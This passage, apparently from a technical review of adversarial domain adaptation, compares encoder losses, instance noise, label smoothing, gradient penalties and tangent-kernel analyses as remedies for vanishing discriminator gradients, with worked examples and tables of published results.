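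The stated aim of the 2015 paper is a representation in which even the best domain classifier performs poorly. The paper does not present the loss as a cure for vanishing gradients or oscillation. Because the discriminator and encoder objectives directly oppose each other, the method alternates between updating the discriminator on the true labels and updating the encoder on the uniform ones.

The gradient of a closely related loss does vanish. In *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, Roy and Boddeti (2019) train an encoder to hide sensitive attributes, such as a person's age, by maximising the entropy of the discriminator's prediction. Like domain confusion, this drives the prediction towards a uniform distribution, and the encoder does not need to know the sensitive label. However, domain confusion minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution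 to the prediction, while Roy and Boddeti minimise the reverse divergence. For two domains, the derivative of their loss with respect to the logit $s$ is $d(1-d)\,s$, which goes to zero as the discriminator becomes confident.

The table gives the size of the gradient on the target feature in the two-point example.

| Encoder loss | $w=1$ | $w=5$ | $w=10$ | $w=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 0.27 | 0.033 | 0.00045 | 0.00000004 |
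| Swapped labels | 0.73 | 4.97 | 10 | 20 |
| Domain confusion | 0.23 | 2.47 | 5 | 10 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.0045 | 0.0000008 |

The encoder has its own loss in Roy and Boddeti's non-zero-sum game, but that is not enough to prevent its gradient from vanishing. The slope of the loss must also stay away from zero when the discriminator is confident and correct.

In DANN, an alignment gradient that grows with the discriminator's confidence can overwhelm the task gradient, because both train the same encoder. With swapped labels and a fixed $\lambda$, alignment has 27 times as much influence at $w=20$ as at $w=1$. ADDA avoids this conflict by learning the task before alignment begins.

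### Accuracy with different encoder losses

If the zero-sum loss were the main obstacle to alignment, swapping the labels should raise accuracy on the target domain. Ganin and Lempitsky tried this in the paper that introduced gradient reversal, expecting stronger gradients early in training when the domains are very different, but observed no significant improvement.

*A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) is more favourable. It replaces gradient reversal with alternating updates and swaps the labels of both domains. This stabilised training in some initial experiments, which counts against the prediction that training with swapped labels must oscillate when both distributions move. But the method changed the update schedule as well as the loss, and the paper recommends trying both versions.

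*Domain-Adversarial Adaptation from MURA to In-House Radiographs* still uses gradient reversal, with a weight of $\lambda(p)=2/(1+e^{-10p})-1$, where $p$ is the fraction of training completed. The weight is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point. It is meant to keep the domain loss from overwhelming the task early on. Since it also multiplies the discriminator's loss, it can slow the discriminator during the period when Tzeng and colleagues expect the gradient to vanish.

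Tzeng and colleagues compared three encoder losses on digit images from MNIST (handwritten), USPS (postal) and SVHN (house numbers). The table shows accuracy on the target domain.

| Source and target | No adaptation | Gradient reversal | Domain confusion | ADDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 75.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 89.4% |
| USPS to MNIST | 57.1% | 73.0% | 66.5% | 90.1% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 60.1% | 73.9% | 68.1% | 76.0% |

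ADDA performs best in each comparison, but it uses both a separate target encoder and swapped labels, so the table does not show which change helped. Gradient reversal and domain confusion are easier to compare because both use a shared encoder. Domain confusion keeps its gradient when the discriminator is confident, yet it beats gradient reversal on only one of the three tasks.

Chadha and Andreopoulos (2018), in *Improved Techniques for Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, isolated the effect of the loss more cleanly. They trained ADDA from SVHN to MNIST with either swapped labels or the zero-sum loss and kept the rest of the procedure the same. They compared the two losses on all ten digits and on the digits 0, 1 and 2 alone, and repeated the comparison with a discriminator that also learned to classify the source digits.

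| Discriminator | Digits | Swapped labels | Zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain only | 3 | 83.1% | 86.6% |
| Domain only | 10 | 78.7% | 79.9% |
| Domain and digit | 3 | 84.7% | 86.8% |
| Domain and digit | 10 | 78.3% | 79.6% |

The zero-sum loss was better in all four comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points. Chadha and Andreopoulos do not report how much accuracy varied between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the results do not support swapped labels. Accuracy on ten digits improved more, to 91.8%, when they replaced both the discriminator's and the encoder's losses with their own designs.

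However, several aspects of the experiment make a vanishing gradient unlikely. The target encoder started as a copy of the source encoder, which Chadha and Andreopoulos recommend so that the two feature distributions are not disjoint at the start. The discriminator received only the classifier's scores, one for each digit, and features with three or ten dimensions can easily fill their space and overlap. The target encoder also had no task loss, so Adam could enlarge a small alignment gradient because no task gradient set the scale of its updates. A DANN with high-dimensional features and a shared encoder has none of these protections and would be a harder test of the zero-sum loss.

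## The case for smoothing the discriminator

The zero-sum loss performed well in Chadha and Andreopoulos's experiments, where the source and target features probably overlapped. This suggests keeping the encoder's loss and changing the discriminator. On this view, the gradient vanishes because nothing stops the discriminator from giving every feature a probability near 0 or 1 and changing its output only in the empty space between the domains, which leaves it flat around the features. Engineers can prevent this by adding noise to the features, softening the domain labels or limiting the discriminator's slope. To succeed, a method has to keep both the loss slope and the logit slope away from zero.

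### Instance noise

After proving that the gradient vanishes, Arjovsky and Bottou suggest breaking the assumptions of their theorems by adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs. This technique is usually called instance noise. In feature alignment, the discriminator receives $z+\varepsilon$ instead of $z$, where $\varepsilon$ is a fresh random vector for each example. Suppose its components are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\tau$. The task classifier can still use the clean features.

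Theorem 3.1 in their paper shows that the noisy features have a density even if the clean ones lie on a thin manifold. For the source domain it is

$$p_{S,\tau}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim S}\big[\mathcal{N}_\tau(z-y)\big],$$

where $y$ is a clean source feature and $\mathcal{N}_\tau$ is the density of the noise. Normal noise has a positive density everywhere, so both noisy distributions cover the whole of feature space. No perfect discriminator exists for them, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is below $\log 2$, and the optimal logit is finite at every point.

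The gradient also gains a useful direction. Let $m_S(z)$ be the average of the source features, weighting each one by how likely the noise is to carry it to $z$, and define $m_T(z)$ in the same way for the target. Theorem 3.2 is then equivalent to saying that gradient descent on the zero-sum loss moves a target feature at $z$ in proportion to

$$\frac{d^*(z)}{\tau^2}\,\big(m_S(z)-m_T(z)\big).$$

The update moves the feature towards nearby source features and away from nearby target features. The noisy density at a point depends on the features around it, so the gradient is no longer uninformative in Zhou and colleagues' sense.

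Arjovsky and Bottou say the push away from other generated samples is strongest where such samples are too common. Their theorem implies the opposite for the push's coefficient, which is larger than the pull's only where real data are more common than generated samples. In the form above, the two effects always have equal weight.

They also advise computing the generator's gradient at noisy samples. Clean generated samples form a set of zero volume, so the discriminator's loss on noisy data does not depend on its outputs for them. A generator that trains on those outputs can exploit the discriminator's errors and produce meaningless samples. When noise is added to the generated samples during the generator's update, the gradient through an optimal discriminator is exactly twice the gradient of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the noisy distributions. Gradient reversal meets this condition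 automatically when the noise layer is between the encoder and the discriminator, because the same forward pass is used to update both networks.

### Matching the noise to the gap

In the two-point example, noise turns the features at $+1$ and $-1$ into normal distributions centred at those points. The optimal logit is $2z/\tau^2$, and the size of the gradient at the clean target feature is $(2/\tau^2)\,\sigma(-2/\tau^2)$. The last column of the table averages the gradient over noisy target features, as Arjovsky and Bottou recommend.

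| Noise $\tau$ | Slope of the optimal logit | Gradient at the clean target feature | Average gradient over noisy target features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.0027 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 32 | 0.0000000000004 | 0.0016 |

The features are 2 units apart, and the gradient is strongest when the noise is about 1 unit. Averaging over noisy features makes the method much less sensitive to the noise level, because a few of them land where the two distributions overlap and receive large gradients. But when the noise is only 0.25 units, almost no gradient remains. Noise with full support is therefore not enough, because the overlap must also contain a reasonable share of the probability.

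An engineer does not know the size of the gap in advance, and it changes as the encoder trains. Arjovsky and Bottou propose annealing the noise, which means starting with a lot and reducing it gradually. This works unless the noise shrinks faster than the features approach each other, in which case the gradient vanishes again.

High-dimensional features make the choice harder. With 256 features and $\tau=1$, the noise moves each feature vector by about 16 units, eight times the gap in the example. Only the noise component along the line between the two domains affects the optimal discriminator's output, but a trained discriminator has to learn that line from noisy examples, which takes more data.

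The dimension also weakens the guarantee in Theorem 3.3, which relates the noisy divergence to the Wasserstein distance between the clean distributions:

$$W(p_S,p_T)\le 2\sqrt{V}+2C\sqrt{\mathrm{JS}(p_{S,\tau},p_{T,\tau})}.$$

Here $V$ is the mean squared length of the noise, and $C$ is the diameter of a ball that contains both noisy distributions, so normal noise has to be truncated. The theorem implies that the clean features are close if the noise is small and the noisy features match. With 256 features, the first term alone is 32 at $\tau=1$ and 0.32 at $\tau=0.01$, so the bound becomes useful only near the end of annealing. Arjovsky and Bottou also note that the noisy divergence depends on the amount of noise and so is not an intrinsic measure of the clean distributions. This led them to the Wasserstein distance.

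An appendix to *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* describes the same dilemma. Adding very little noise gives both distributions full support in theory, but leaves so little probability between them that the discriminator can still form a sharp boundary there. Adding more noise helps the gradient but makes the generator learn a noisy distribution. The best amount of noise depends on the distance between the distributions and the discriminator's capacity.

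The second objection needs a qualification if both domains receive the same noise. Gaussian noise never makes two different distributions exactly equal, so if the noisy features match perfectly, the clean ones do too. But the noise can make small differences hard to detect. With $\tau=1$ and one domain's features at $0.01$ and the other's at $-0.01$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is only about 0.00005, which a discriminator could not detect in a realistic sample. A gap of that size would spoil fine detail in an image generator's output but would rarely change a classifier's predictions.

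Noise also lets the encoder lower its loss without aligning the features. If the encoder multiplies all the features by 0.001, noise of a fixed size hides the difference between the domains. Shrinking the features lowers a Wasserstein encoder's loss too. Adding the noise to the task classifier's input as well would remove much of the benefit of shrinking, because shrunken features would then be useless for the task.

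### A discriminator that is linear in its input

*Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* avoids noise by restricting the form of the discriminator. The paper concerns flow models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. At each step, the generator outputs a velocity, which specifies how fast and in what direction the current image should change. Each training example provides a velocity for comparison, calculated from a real image and the noise mixed with it.

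A discriminator that took the velocity as an ordinary input would face the problem of disjoint supports, since the correct velocity for a given noisy image is a single point. Instead, the discriminator network assigns a number $D(x,t)$ to each noisy image $x$ at time $t$. The score of a velocity $v$ is the rate at which this number changes as the image moves with that velocity:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial x}\,v+\frac{\partial D}{\partial t}.$$

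The score is linear in $v$, so its slope is the same at every velocity. Unlike the perfect discriminator in Arjovsky and Bottou's theorem, it cannot be flat around the generated velocities and steep elsewhere.

A linear score does not keep the slope of the loss from vanishing. In the two-point example, the discriminator $\sigma(wz)$ has a linear logit, but its zero-sum gradient still vanishes. The flow model avoids this with a least-squares loss. Its discriminator is trained to give scores of $+1$ to training velocities and $-1$ to generated ones, while the generator is trained to produce velocities that score $+1$. At a score of $-1$, the generator's loss has a slope of $-4$. The remedy therefore combines a restricted discriminator with a separate encoder loss.

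The method worked without gradient penalties or added noise. Ten extra epochs of adversarial training lowered an existing image model's Fréchet inception distance from 8.26 to 3.63, while ten more epochs of its ordinary training left it at 8.64. The 3.63 result used 16 discriminator updates per generator update. Using 32 gave 3.68, but training diverged with eight, so the danger in this system was training the discriminator too little.

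The idea does not transfer directly to feature alignment. A linear discriminator is enough for a flow model because the correct velocity at each point is the average of the training velocities, and a linear score can compare averages. Feature alignment has to match whole distributions. If half the source features are at $+1$ and half at $-1$, while every target feature is at 0, the two averages are equal and a linear discriminator cannot distinguish the domains.

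### Environment label smoothing

Zhang and colleagues change the labels instead of the features. Their method, environment label smoothing, replaces the label "source" with a target probability $\gamma$ for the source and $1-\gamma$ for the target, where $\gamma$ is between 0.5 and 1. The discriminator's loss on a source feature becomes

$$-\gamma\log d(z)-(1-\gamma)\log(1-d(z)),$$

and a target feature has the two weights exchanged. With more than two domains, the other domains share the probability $1-\gamma$ equally. The method adds no parameters or training steps and takes only a few lines of code.

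With smoothed labels, the optimal discriminator is

$$d^*(z)=\frac{\gamma\,p_S(z)+(1-\gamma)\,p_T(z)}{p_S(z)+p_T(z)},$$

which always lies between $1-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. Zhang and colleagues prove that training against this discriminator minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two mixtures. One consists of a share $\gamma$ of the source distribution and $1-\gamma$ of the target, and the other has the shares reversed. At $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary DANN. At $\gamma=0.5$ the mixtures are identical, so the divergence is zero and the encoder receives no alignment gradient.

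One argument for label smoothing is that it resembles instance noise, because mixing the distributions makes them more likely to share support. The mixtures do have the same support, but this does not produce a gradient. Instance noise spreads each feature into the space around it, so the overlap grows as the features approach each other, whereas label smoothing only moves probability between places where features already are. If the supports are disjoint, the divergence between the mixtures is $\log 2-H(\gamma)$, where $H(\gamma)=-\gamma\log\gamma-(1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma=0.9$, smoothing lowers the maximum divergence from 0.69 to 0.37, but the divergence still does not change with distance.

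The loss slopes, $d-\gamma$ on a source feature and $d-(1-\gamma)$ on a target feature, lead to the same conclusion. On disjoint supports, the optimal discriminator outputs $\gamma$ on every source feature and $1-\gamma$ on every target feature, so both slopes are zero. Smoothed cross-entropy reaches zero slope at a finite logit ($\log 9$, or about 2.2, for $\gamma=0.9$), whereas ordinary cross-entropy approaches it only as the logit goes to infinity.

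The table applies this to the two-point example. A positive gradient moves the features together, and a negative one moves them apart.

| Weight $w$ | Ordinary labels | Smoothed labels, $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 2.2 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.033 | $-0.47$ |

Smoothing reduces the gradient at every weight up to the optimum. Beyond the optimum, the discriminator is overconfident relative to its smoothed labels, so the zero-sum encoder raises the discriminator's loss by moving the features further apart. The gradient at $w=5$ is large but has the wrong sign.

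Both networks can stop at $w=2.2$ with the features still at $\pm1$, since neither receives a gradient there. If the features are free parameters, small disturbances from this point decay when the discriminator's learning rate is more than about 2.4 times the encoder's. With ordinary labels, the features always move toward each other, however slowly.

Zhang and colleagues reach a different conclusion in Proposition 4. For a discriminator within $\epsilon$ of the perfect one, they derive a limit of $2(1-\gamma)C$ on the encoder's gradient as $\epsilon$ goes to zero, where $C$ is the maximum size of the encoder Jacobian. With $\gamma=0.9$ the limit is $0.2C$, compared with zero for ordinary labels. But the proof gives this as an upper bound, so the gradient could still be zero. A later line restates the bound as an equality without further argument.

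The proof also wrongly assumes that the optimal discriminator outputs 1 on source features and 0 on target features. With smoothed labels, the optimal outputs are $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$. At these values, the loss slope and the discriminator's gradient both shrink as $\epsilon$ falls, so the encoder's gradient shrinks like $\epsilon^2$. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, each domain contributes at most about $0.0003C$, compared with $0.01C$ under ordinary labels. On disjoint supports, smoothing therefore makes the gradient vanish faster as the discriminator approaches its optimum.

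According to the analysis of oscillating gradients in another appendix of the same paper, smoothing pulls the gradient at the features towards zero, which agrees with the two-point example. This effect more plausibly explains the method's benefits, since a smaller gradient can stabilise training that would otherwise oscillate.

Two other theoretical arguments for the method are weaker than they appear. In a toy model with one parameter in each network, smoothing raises the largest usable learning rate by a factor of $1/(2\gamma-1)$, which is 1.25 for $\gamma=0.9$. It also multiplies the gradients near the equilibrium by $2\gamma-1$, or 0.8. The higher learning rate therefore only restores the original step size and does not produce the faster convergence that Zhang and colleagues describe.

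The other argument concerns wrong domain labels. If a fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong, and $\gamma^*$ is the best setting for clean labels, the best setting becomes $(\gamma^*-e)/(1-2e)$. For $\gamma^*=0.9$ and 10% wrong labels, this equals 1, which means no smoothing. Wrong labels already soften the average label, so under this formula noisier data needs less smoothing.

### Accuracy with smoothed labels

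Smoothing usually improved DANN in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on images, text, molecules and sensor recordings. The table shows average precision for the molecules in OGB-MolPCBA and accuracy in per cent for everything else.

| Dataset and task | No alignment | DANN | DANN with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31, objects in three image styles | 79.5 | 86.5 | 87.7 |
| Rotating MNIST, target domains only | 45.0 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
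| VLCS, photographs from four collections | 77.8 | 80.8 | 81.5 |
| PACS, photographs, art, cartoons and sketches | 87.2 | 86.1 | 87.5 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments, worst group | 56.0 | 61.7 | 66.0 |
| HHAR, activities recorded by smart devices | 84.3 | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| RxRx1, microscope images of cells | 35.9 | 22.9 | 26.7 |
| OGB-MolPCBA, properties of molecules | 27.2 | 14.1 | 17.2 |

Only the Office-31 and Rotating MNIST rows test adaptation to an unlabelled target domain. The other rows test domain generalisation, in which the discriminator aligns several labelled source domains and the model does not see the target domain until the test.

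The paper's largest reported gain, from 52.1% to 62.1% accuracy, is on Rotating MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the source images are rotated by up to 45 degrees and seven target domains cover the rest of the circle. The 62.1% includes the 98.4% accuracy on the source domain, while the averages for all the other methods leave the source out. On the target domains alone, accuracy rises from 52.2% to 56.9%, which is still a clear improvement. The paper also reports beating CIDA, a method for domains that vary continuously, but CIDA's 57.1% is slightly higher than the corrected figure. More than a third of the total gain comes from a single range of angles.

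On CivilComments, accuracy for the worst demographic group rises by about four points. Each figure has a spread of 2.2 points over three runs, so the size of this gain is uncertain. Group DRO, which directly optimises for the worst group, scores 69.1%.

One possible explanation for the gains is that smoothing weakens alignment. On HHAR, RxRx1 and OGB-MolPCBA, DANN does worse than training with no alignment, and smoothing recovers part of the lost performance. Any change that reduced the discriminator's influence might do the same. A variant that lowers $\gamma$ steadily during training gives this explanation some support. By the end of training, its labels give every domain equal probability and so contain no information about the domain, yet the variant matched or beat the best fixed $\gamma$ on PACS.

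Weaker alignment does not fully explain the benefit of smoothing. On Office-31, alignment helps a lot, and smoothing adds another 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues also argue that lowering the alignment weight $\lambda$ cannot replace smoothing. When they trained a network to recognise the same person in images from different cameras, DANN's loss became infinite with every setting they tried. With smoothing, the network trained normally and came close to the best specialised methods. This is strong evidence that smoothing can stabilise training, but an infinite loss is a different failure from a vanishing gradient.

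Overconfidence on finite data is another possible explanation. With ordinary labels, the discriminator can keep lowering its loss by raising its logits without limit on examples it has memorised, whereas with smoothed labels at $\gamma=0.9$ the loss is lowest at logits of about 2.2. The best $\gamma$ tended to be lower for datasets with more domains, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a greater risk of overfitting. On PACS, smoothing also made the sum of the encoder's adversarial gradients steadier during training. However, the discriminator in that experiment took five steps for each encoder step and already had a gradient penalty, so the steadier gradient cannot show that smoothing prevents vanishing.

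Some of the smaller differences may be due to how settings were selected. For domain generalisation, the paper's models were chosen by their accuracy on validation data from the test domain. Smoothing adds a setting to tune, which gives the method more chances to fit that data.

### Penalties on the discriminator's slope

The gradient penalty that Gulrajani and colleagues designed for a Wasserstein critic pulls the slope towards 1. A zero-centred penalty pulls it towards 0 by adding

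$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat z}\big[\|\nabla_{\hat z}s(\hat z)\|^2\big]$$

to the discriminator's loss, where $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty. The choice of the points $\hat z$ determines what the penalty can achieve.

*Which Training Methods for GANs Do Actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) applies the gradient penalty at real samples (R1) or generated samples (R2), and many GANs now use this version. It was designed to stop oscillation. When the generated distribution matches the real one, a discriminator with any remaining slope would push the generator away from the solution, and the penalty removes that slope.

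Thanh-Tung and colleagues object that a gradient penalty applied only at the samples does not restrict the discriminator between them. The perfect discriminator in Arjovsky and Bottou's theorem has zero loss, and because it is flat at every sample, it also has zero penalty. An unrestricted discriminator can therefore satisfy R1 and R2 while passing no gradient to the encoder. If R1 and R2 prevent vanishing gradients in practice, it must be because the networks used cannot easily be flat at every sample and steep in between.

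One gradient penalty applies to the discriminator's squared slope at random points on straight lines between real and generated features. It penalizes a sudden change in score more than a gradual one because, for a given difference in score between two features, the average squared slope is smallest when the score rises at a constant rate. The discriminator therefore has a nonzero slope at the features as well as between them.

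For features at $+a$ and $-a$, the best logit between them is $wz$, and the discriminator minimises $2\log(1+e^{-wa})+\rho w^2$. Unlike the loss without a penalty, this has a minimum at a finite weight. The table gives the gradient on each feature for $\rho=0.1$.

| Features at | Slope of the logit | Size of the zero-sum gradient |
|---|---|---|
| $\pm0.01$ | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| $\pm0.1$ | 0.49 | 0.24 |
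| $\pm1$ | 1.63 | 0.27 |
| $\pm5$ | 0.82 | 0.013 |
| $\pm10$ | 0.52 | 0.0028 |

With the penalty, the gradient stays above zero at the discriminator's optimum, even with disjoint supports and a zero-sum loss. The general argument for vanishing gradients relies on the discriminator being free to set each score, and the penalty removes that freedom by penalizing large differences in score. As the features meet, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the distance between them, so they can settle without overshooting, whereas with a Wasserstein critic they overshoot. The gradient is weak when the features are far apart, but it falls much more slowly than it would under a fixed limit on the slope. The strength of the penalty, like the amount of noise, has to suit the gap.

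Thanh-Tung and colleagues compared the penalties on handwritten digits and ImageNet. On the digits, with five discriminator updates per generator update, GANs with no penalty, the penalty at samples, or the slope-1 penalty learned nothing in 10,000 iterations. The GAN with the penalty between samples produced recognisable digits after 1,000 iterations. On ImageNet, the penalty between samples gave a consistently higher inception score than the penalty at samples, and both beat the penalised Wasserstein GAN by a wide margin.

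The digit experiment comes closest to the problem of an overtrained discriminator, and it supports a penalty between the samples. But the ImageNet result shows that a penalty at the samples can also work well, despite the theoretical objection. Both experiments used image GANs. Neither measured the generator's gradient, and Thanh-Tung and colleagues attribute the benefit to better generalisation and to preventing exploding gradients.

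A slope limit of 1 may be too loose for cross-entropy. If features have 256 independent components with unit variance, two random feature vectors are about 23 units apart. A discriminator with slope 1 along the line between them can assign them logits of $+11.5$ and $-11.5$. The wrong domain then gets a probability of 0.00001, and the zero-sum gradient is negligible.

Spectral normalisation also allows the zero-sum gradient to become negligible when the features are far apart. This method, from a 2018 paper by Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by its largest singular value, the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. With standard activation functions such as rectifier units, the slope of the logit then cannot exceed 1 anywhere, including in the gaps between samples. This is only a maximum, and the slope may be much smaller in a network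 with many layers.

Slope limits and penalties depend on the scale of the features, so the encoder can make the domains harder to tell apart by shrinking the features. Label smoothing avoids this weakness because the Jensen-Shannon divergence does not depend on scale.

Discriminator augmentation applies random transformations, such as shifts or colour changes, to both real and generated images before they reach the discriminator. Like instance noise, it spreads each example over a range of inputs and makes memorisation harder. It makes the domains overlap only if a transformation can bring an example from one close to an example from the other. Small shifts would not make a drawing resemble a photograph, for example, so augmentation may reduce overfitting without closing the gap between domains.

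Recent image generators often combine several of these methods. R3GAN, which Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses R1 and R2 together with a loss that compares a real and a generated sample directly. If their scores are $s_{\text{real}}$ and $s_{\text{gen}}$, the discriminator minimises $-\log\sigma(s_{\text{real}}-s_{\text{gen}})$, and the generator minimises the same expression with the scores exchanged. The generator's loss slope is therefore close to 1 when the discriminator is confident and correct, as it is for swapped labels, which keeps the gradient from vanishing. The penalty keeps the gradient from growing without limit. In the two-point example, with a linear logit and $\rho=0.1$, it stops $w$ at about 1.06, and each feature receives a gradient of about 0.95.

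Even this combination may not be enough to prevent vanishing gradients. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* reports that its predecessor used a paired loss of this kind with R1 and R2 and still had the problem. The predecessor also relied on discriminator augmentation and on resetting the discriminator during training.

### Which loss to smooth

Evidence from image generators that a smoother discriminator helps may not carry over to domain adaptation. In *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*, Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022) found that the effect of smoothing depends on which loss is smoothed. They studied smoothness with respect to the network's parameters, meaning that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the loss. Seeking a smooth minimum of the task loss improved accuracy on the target domain. Doing the same for the adversarial loss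 reduced accuracy, which they attribute to the discriminator estimating the divergence less well. Their method, SDAT, therefore smooths only the task loss.

This result suggests that not every form of smoothing helps, but it does not directly contradict the case for noise or gradient penalties, which limit how much the discriminator's output changes as the features change. A discriminator can be smooth in its parameters and steep in feature space, or the reverse. Rangwani and colleagues' explanation is still relevant, because strong noise or a strong penalty also moves the discriminator away from the true density ratio. The encoder then gains a usable gradient, but the estimate of the divergence becomes less accurate.

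Zhang and colleagues added label smoothing to SDAT, which provides a partial test of combining it with a smooth task loss. On Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four image styles, average accuracy rose from 71.8% to 72.6% with one network and from 84.3% to 84.6% with a stronger one. On Office-31 it rose from 89.8% to 90.4%. A less confident discriminator was therefore compatible with a smooth task loss, but the gains were below one percentage point, and the tables for these two datasets don't report variation between runs.

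## The case for analysing the discriminator as it is actually trained

Wasserstein critics, swapped labels, noise and gradient penalties were all motivated by theorems about an optimal discriminator. Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2022), in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs*, argue that these theorems don't describe discriminators as they are trained in practice. A real discriminator is a neural network that takes a few gradient steps on a finite sample while the generator stays fixed. GANs without a Lipschitz constraint already trained adequately, although the theory predicts that they should have received no gradient. On this view, the analysis is at fault, and the gradient depends on the discriminator's architecture and how long it trains.

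### What the loss leaves undetermined

The discriminator is trained on finite samples, so its loss depends only on its outputs at the training examples. Two discriminators that agree there have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. Franceschi and colleagues conclude that if the discriminator can be any function, its training problem has either no solution or infinitely many. Cross-entropy has no solution when the two samples have no point in common, because pushing the logits further in the correct direction always lowers the loss. Least squares has infinitely many solutions, some flat around the examples, some steep there and some not differentiable. The perfect discriminator in Arjovsky and Bottou's theorem is one of many functions that separate the data, and the loss gives no reason to expect training to find it.

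The generator can also receive a nonzero gradient when the value of its loss is constant. Franceschi and colleagues take one real point at 0, one generated point at $\theta$, and a least-squares loss. The optimal discriminator gives the real point a score of 1 and the generated point a score of $-1$, wherever $\theta$ is. The generator's loss is the squared score, so it always equals 1, and its derivative in $\theta$ is zero. But backpropagation holds the discriminator fixed, so if the discriminator has a slope at the generated point, moving the point changes its score and the generator receives a gradient.

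This works only because the least-squares GAN is not zero-sum. At a score of $-1$, the discriminator's loss has zero slope, while the generator's loss has slope $-2$. In a zero-sum game, a constant optimal loss does mean a zero gradient if the discriminator reaches its optimum with a finite slope.

### The tangent kernel

A neural network cannot set its score at each point independently. Every training step changes parameters that affect the score everywhere, so raising the score of one feature also changes the scores of others. The neural tangent kernel measures this coupling. For a discriminator with parameters $\theta_d$ and score $s$, it is

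$$k(z,z')=\nabla_{\theta_d}s(z)\cdot\nabla_{\theta_d}s(z').$$

If the discriminator takes a small step with learning rate $\mu$ on an example at $z'$, where its loss has slope $\varphi'$, the score at any other point $z$ changes by $-\mu\,\varphi'\,k(z,z')$.

The kernel usually changes as the network trains. Arthur Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that it stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, and Franceschi and colleagues apply this result to the discriminator. Adding up all the steps gives its score after a training time $t$, which is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate:

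$$s_t(z)=s_0(z)+\sum_i c_i(t)\,k(z,z_i).$$

The sum runs over the training features $z_i$. The loss determines the coefficients $c_i$, and the architecture determines $k$. Since the formula gives a score at every point in feature space, training selects one discriminator from all those that fit the data. Franceschi and colleagues prove that this discriminator is smooth for standard fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with smooth activation functions. With rectifier units and biases, it is smooth almost everywhere. The encoder therefore receives a well-defined gradient.

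A well-defined gradient could still be tiny or point the wrong way. For the linear loss, the theory also gives its direction. A critic that starts from zero has the score

$$s_t(z)=t\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\big[k(z,f(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\big[k(z,f(x))\big]\Big).$$

Each source feature raises the score nearby, and each target feature lowers it nearby. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares distributions using a function of the same form. If the critic restarts from zero before every generator update and each generated point can move independently, the generated data follow the gradient of the squared MMD under the critic's kernel.

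This argument uses no Lipschitz constraint, and Franceschi and colleagues say it contradicts the common claim that one is necessary. Something still has to limit the critic, because its slope grows in proportion to the training time $t$. In their account, a short training time limits it, which fits the usual practice of giving the discriminator only a few steps.

The kernel also has some of the same effects as instance noise. With a Gaussian kernel and the linear loss, the trained critic has the same shape as the best critic for noisy data when the size of its scores is penalised. With least squares, a critic with a suitable kernel converges to 1 on real points and $-1$ on generated ones. If it starts from zero, it converges to the function that fits those values with the smallest norm, as defined by the kernel, so its slope stays bounded however long it trains.

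### Eight Gaussians

Franceschi and colleagues tested the theory on 500 real points from eight Gaussian clusters, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 5. The 500 generated points started as samples from a standard normal distribution at the circle's centre. Each point followed the discriminator's gradient for 20,000 steps, without a generator network. One discriminator was an infinitely wide network, computed using the kernel. The other had three hidden layers of 128 units and took one training step each time the points moved. Both used either the linear loss without a constraint or the least-squares loss.

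With rectifier units and the linear loss, the infinitely wide discriminator moved the points perfectly onto the target distribution. With the least-squares loss, it left a Sinkhorn divergence (an approximation of a Wasserstein distance) of 0.076, averaged over three runs, while the 128-unit network left 3.07. Width may not explain the whole difference, because the step size for the points was also 1,000 times smaller with the 128-unit network.

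The choice of activation function mattered as much. With sigmoid-like units and least squares, the divergence was 7.35 for the infinitely wide discriminator and 7.41 for the 128-unit one. Half the mean squared transport distance from the starting cloud to the clusters is also about 7, so if the divergence uses that scale, the points ended up no closer to the clusters than they began. Franceschi and colleagues had already multiplied the step size by 1,000 for sigmoid units because the gradients were small. A smooth discriminator with a well-defined gradient can therefore still fail to train a generator.

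The experiments do not include cross-entropy. In the paper's formulation, the original GAN pairs a cross-entropy discriminator with a non-saturating generator loss, and Franceschi and colleagues leave the full solution for that discriminator as an open problem.

### Gradient reversal with a wide discriminator

DANN combines cross-entropy with a zero-sum encoder loss, and the two-point example is simple enough to solve. Let the discriminator be infinitely wide and start from zero, and suppose its kernel treats the source feature $z_S$ and the target feature $z_T$ alike, so that $k(z_S,z_S)=k(z_T,z_T)$. Write $\kappa=k(z_S,z_S)-k(z_S,z_T)$. If the logit at the source feature is $u$, the logit at the target feature is $-u$, and gradient descent on the discriminator's loss gives

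$$\frac{du}{dt}=\frac{\kappa}{1+e^u},\qquad\text{so}\qquad u+e^u=1+\kappa t.$$

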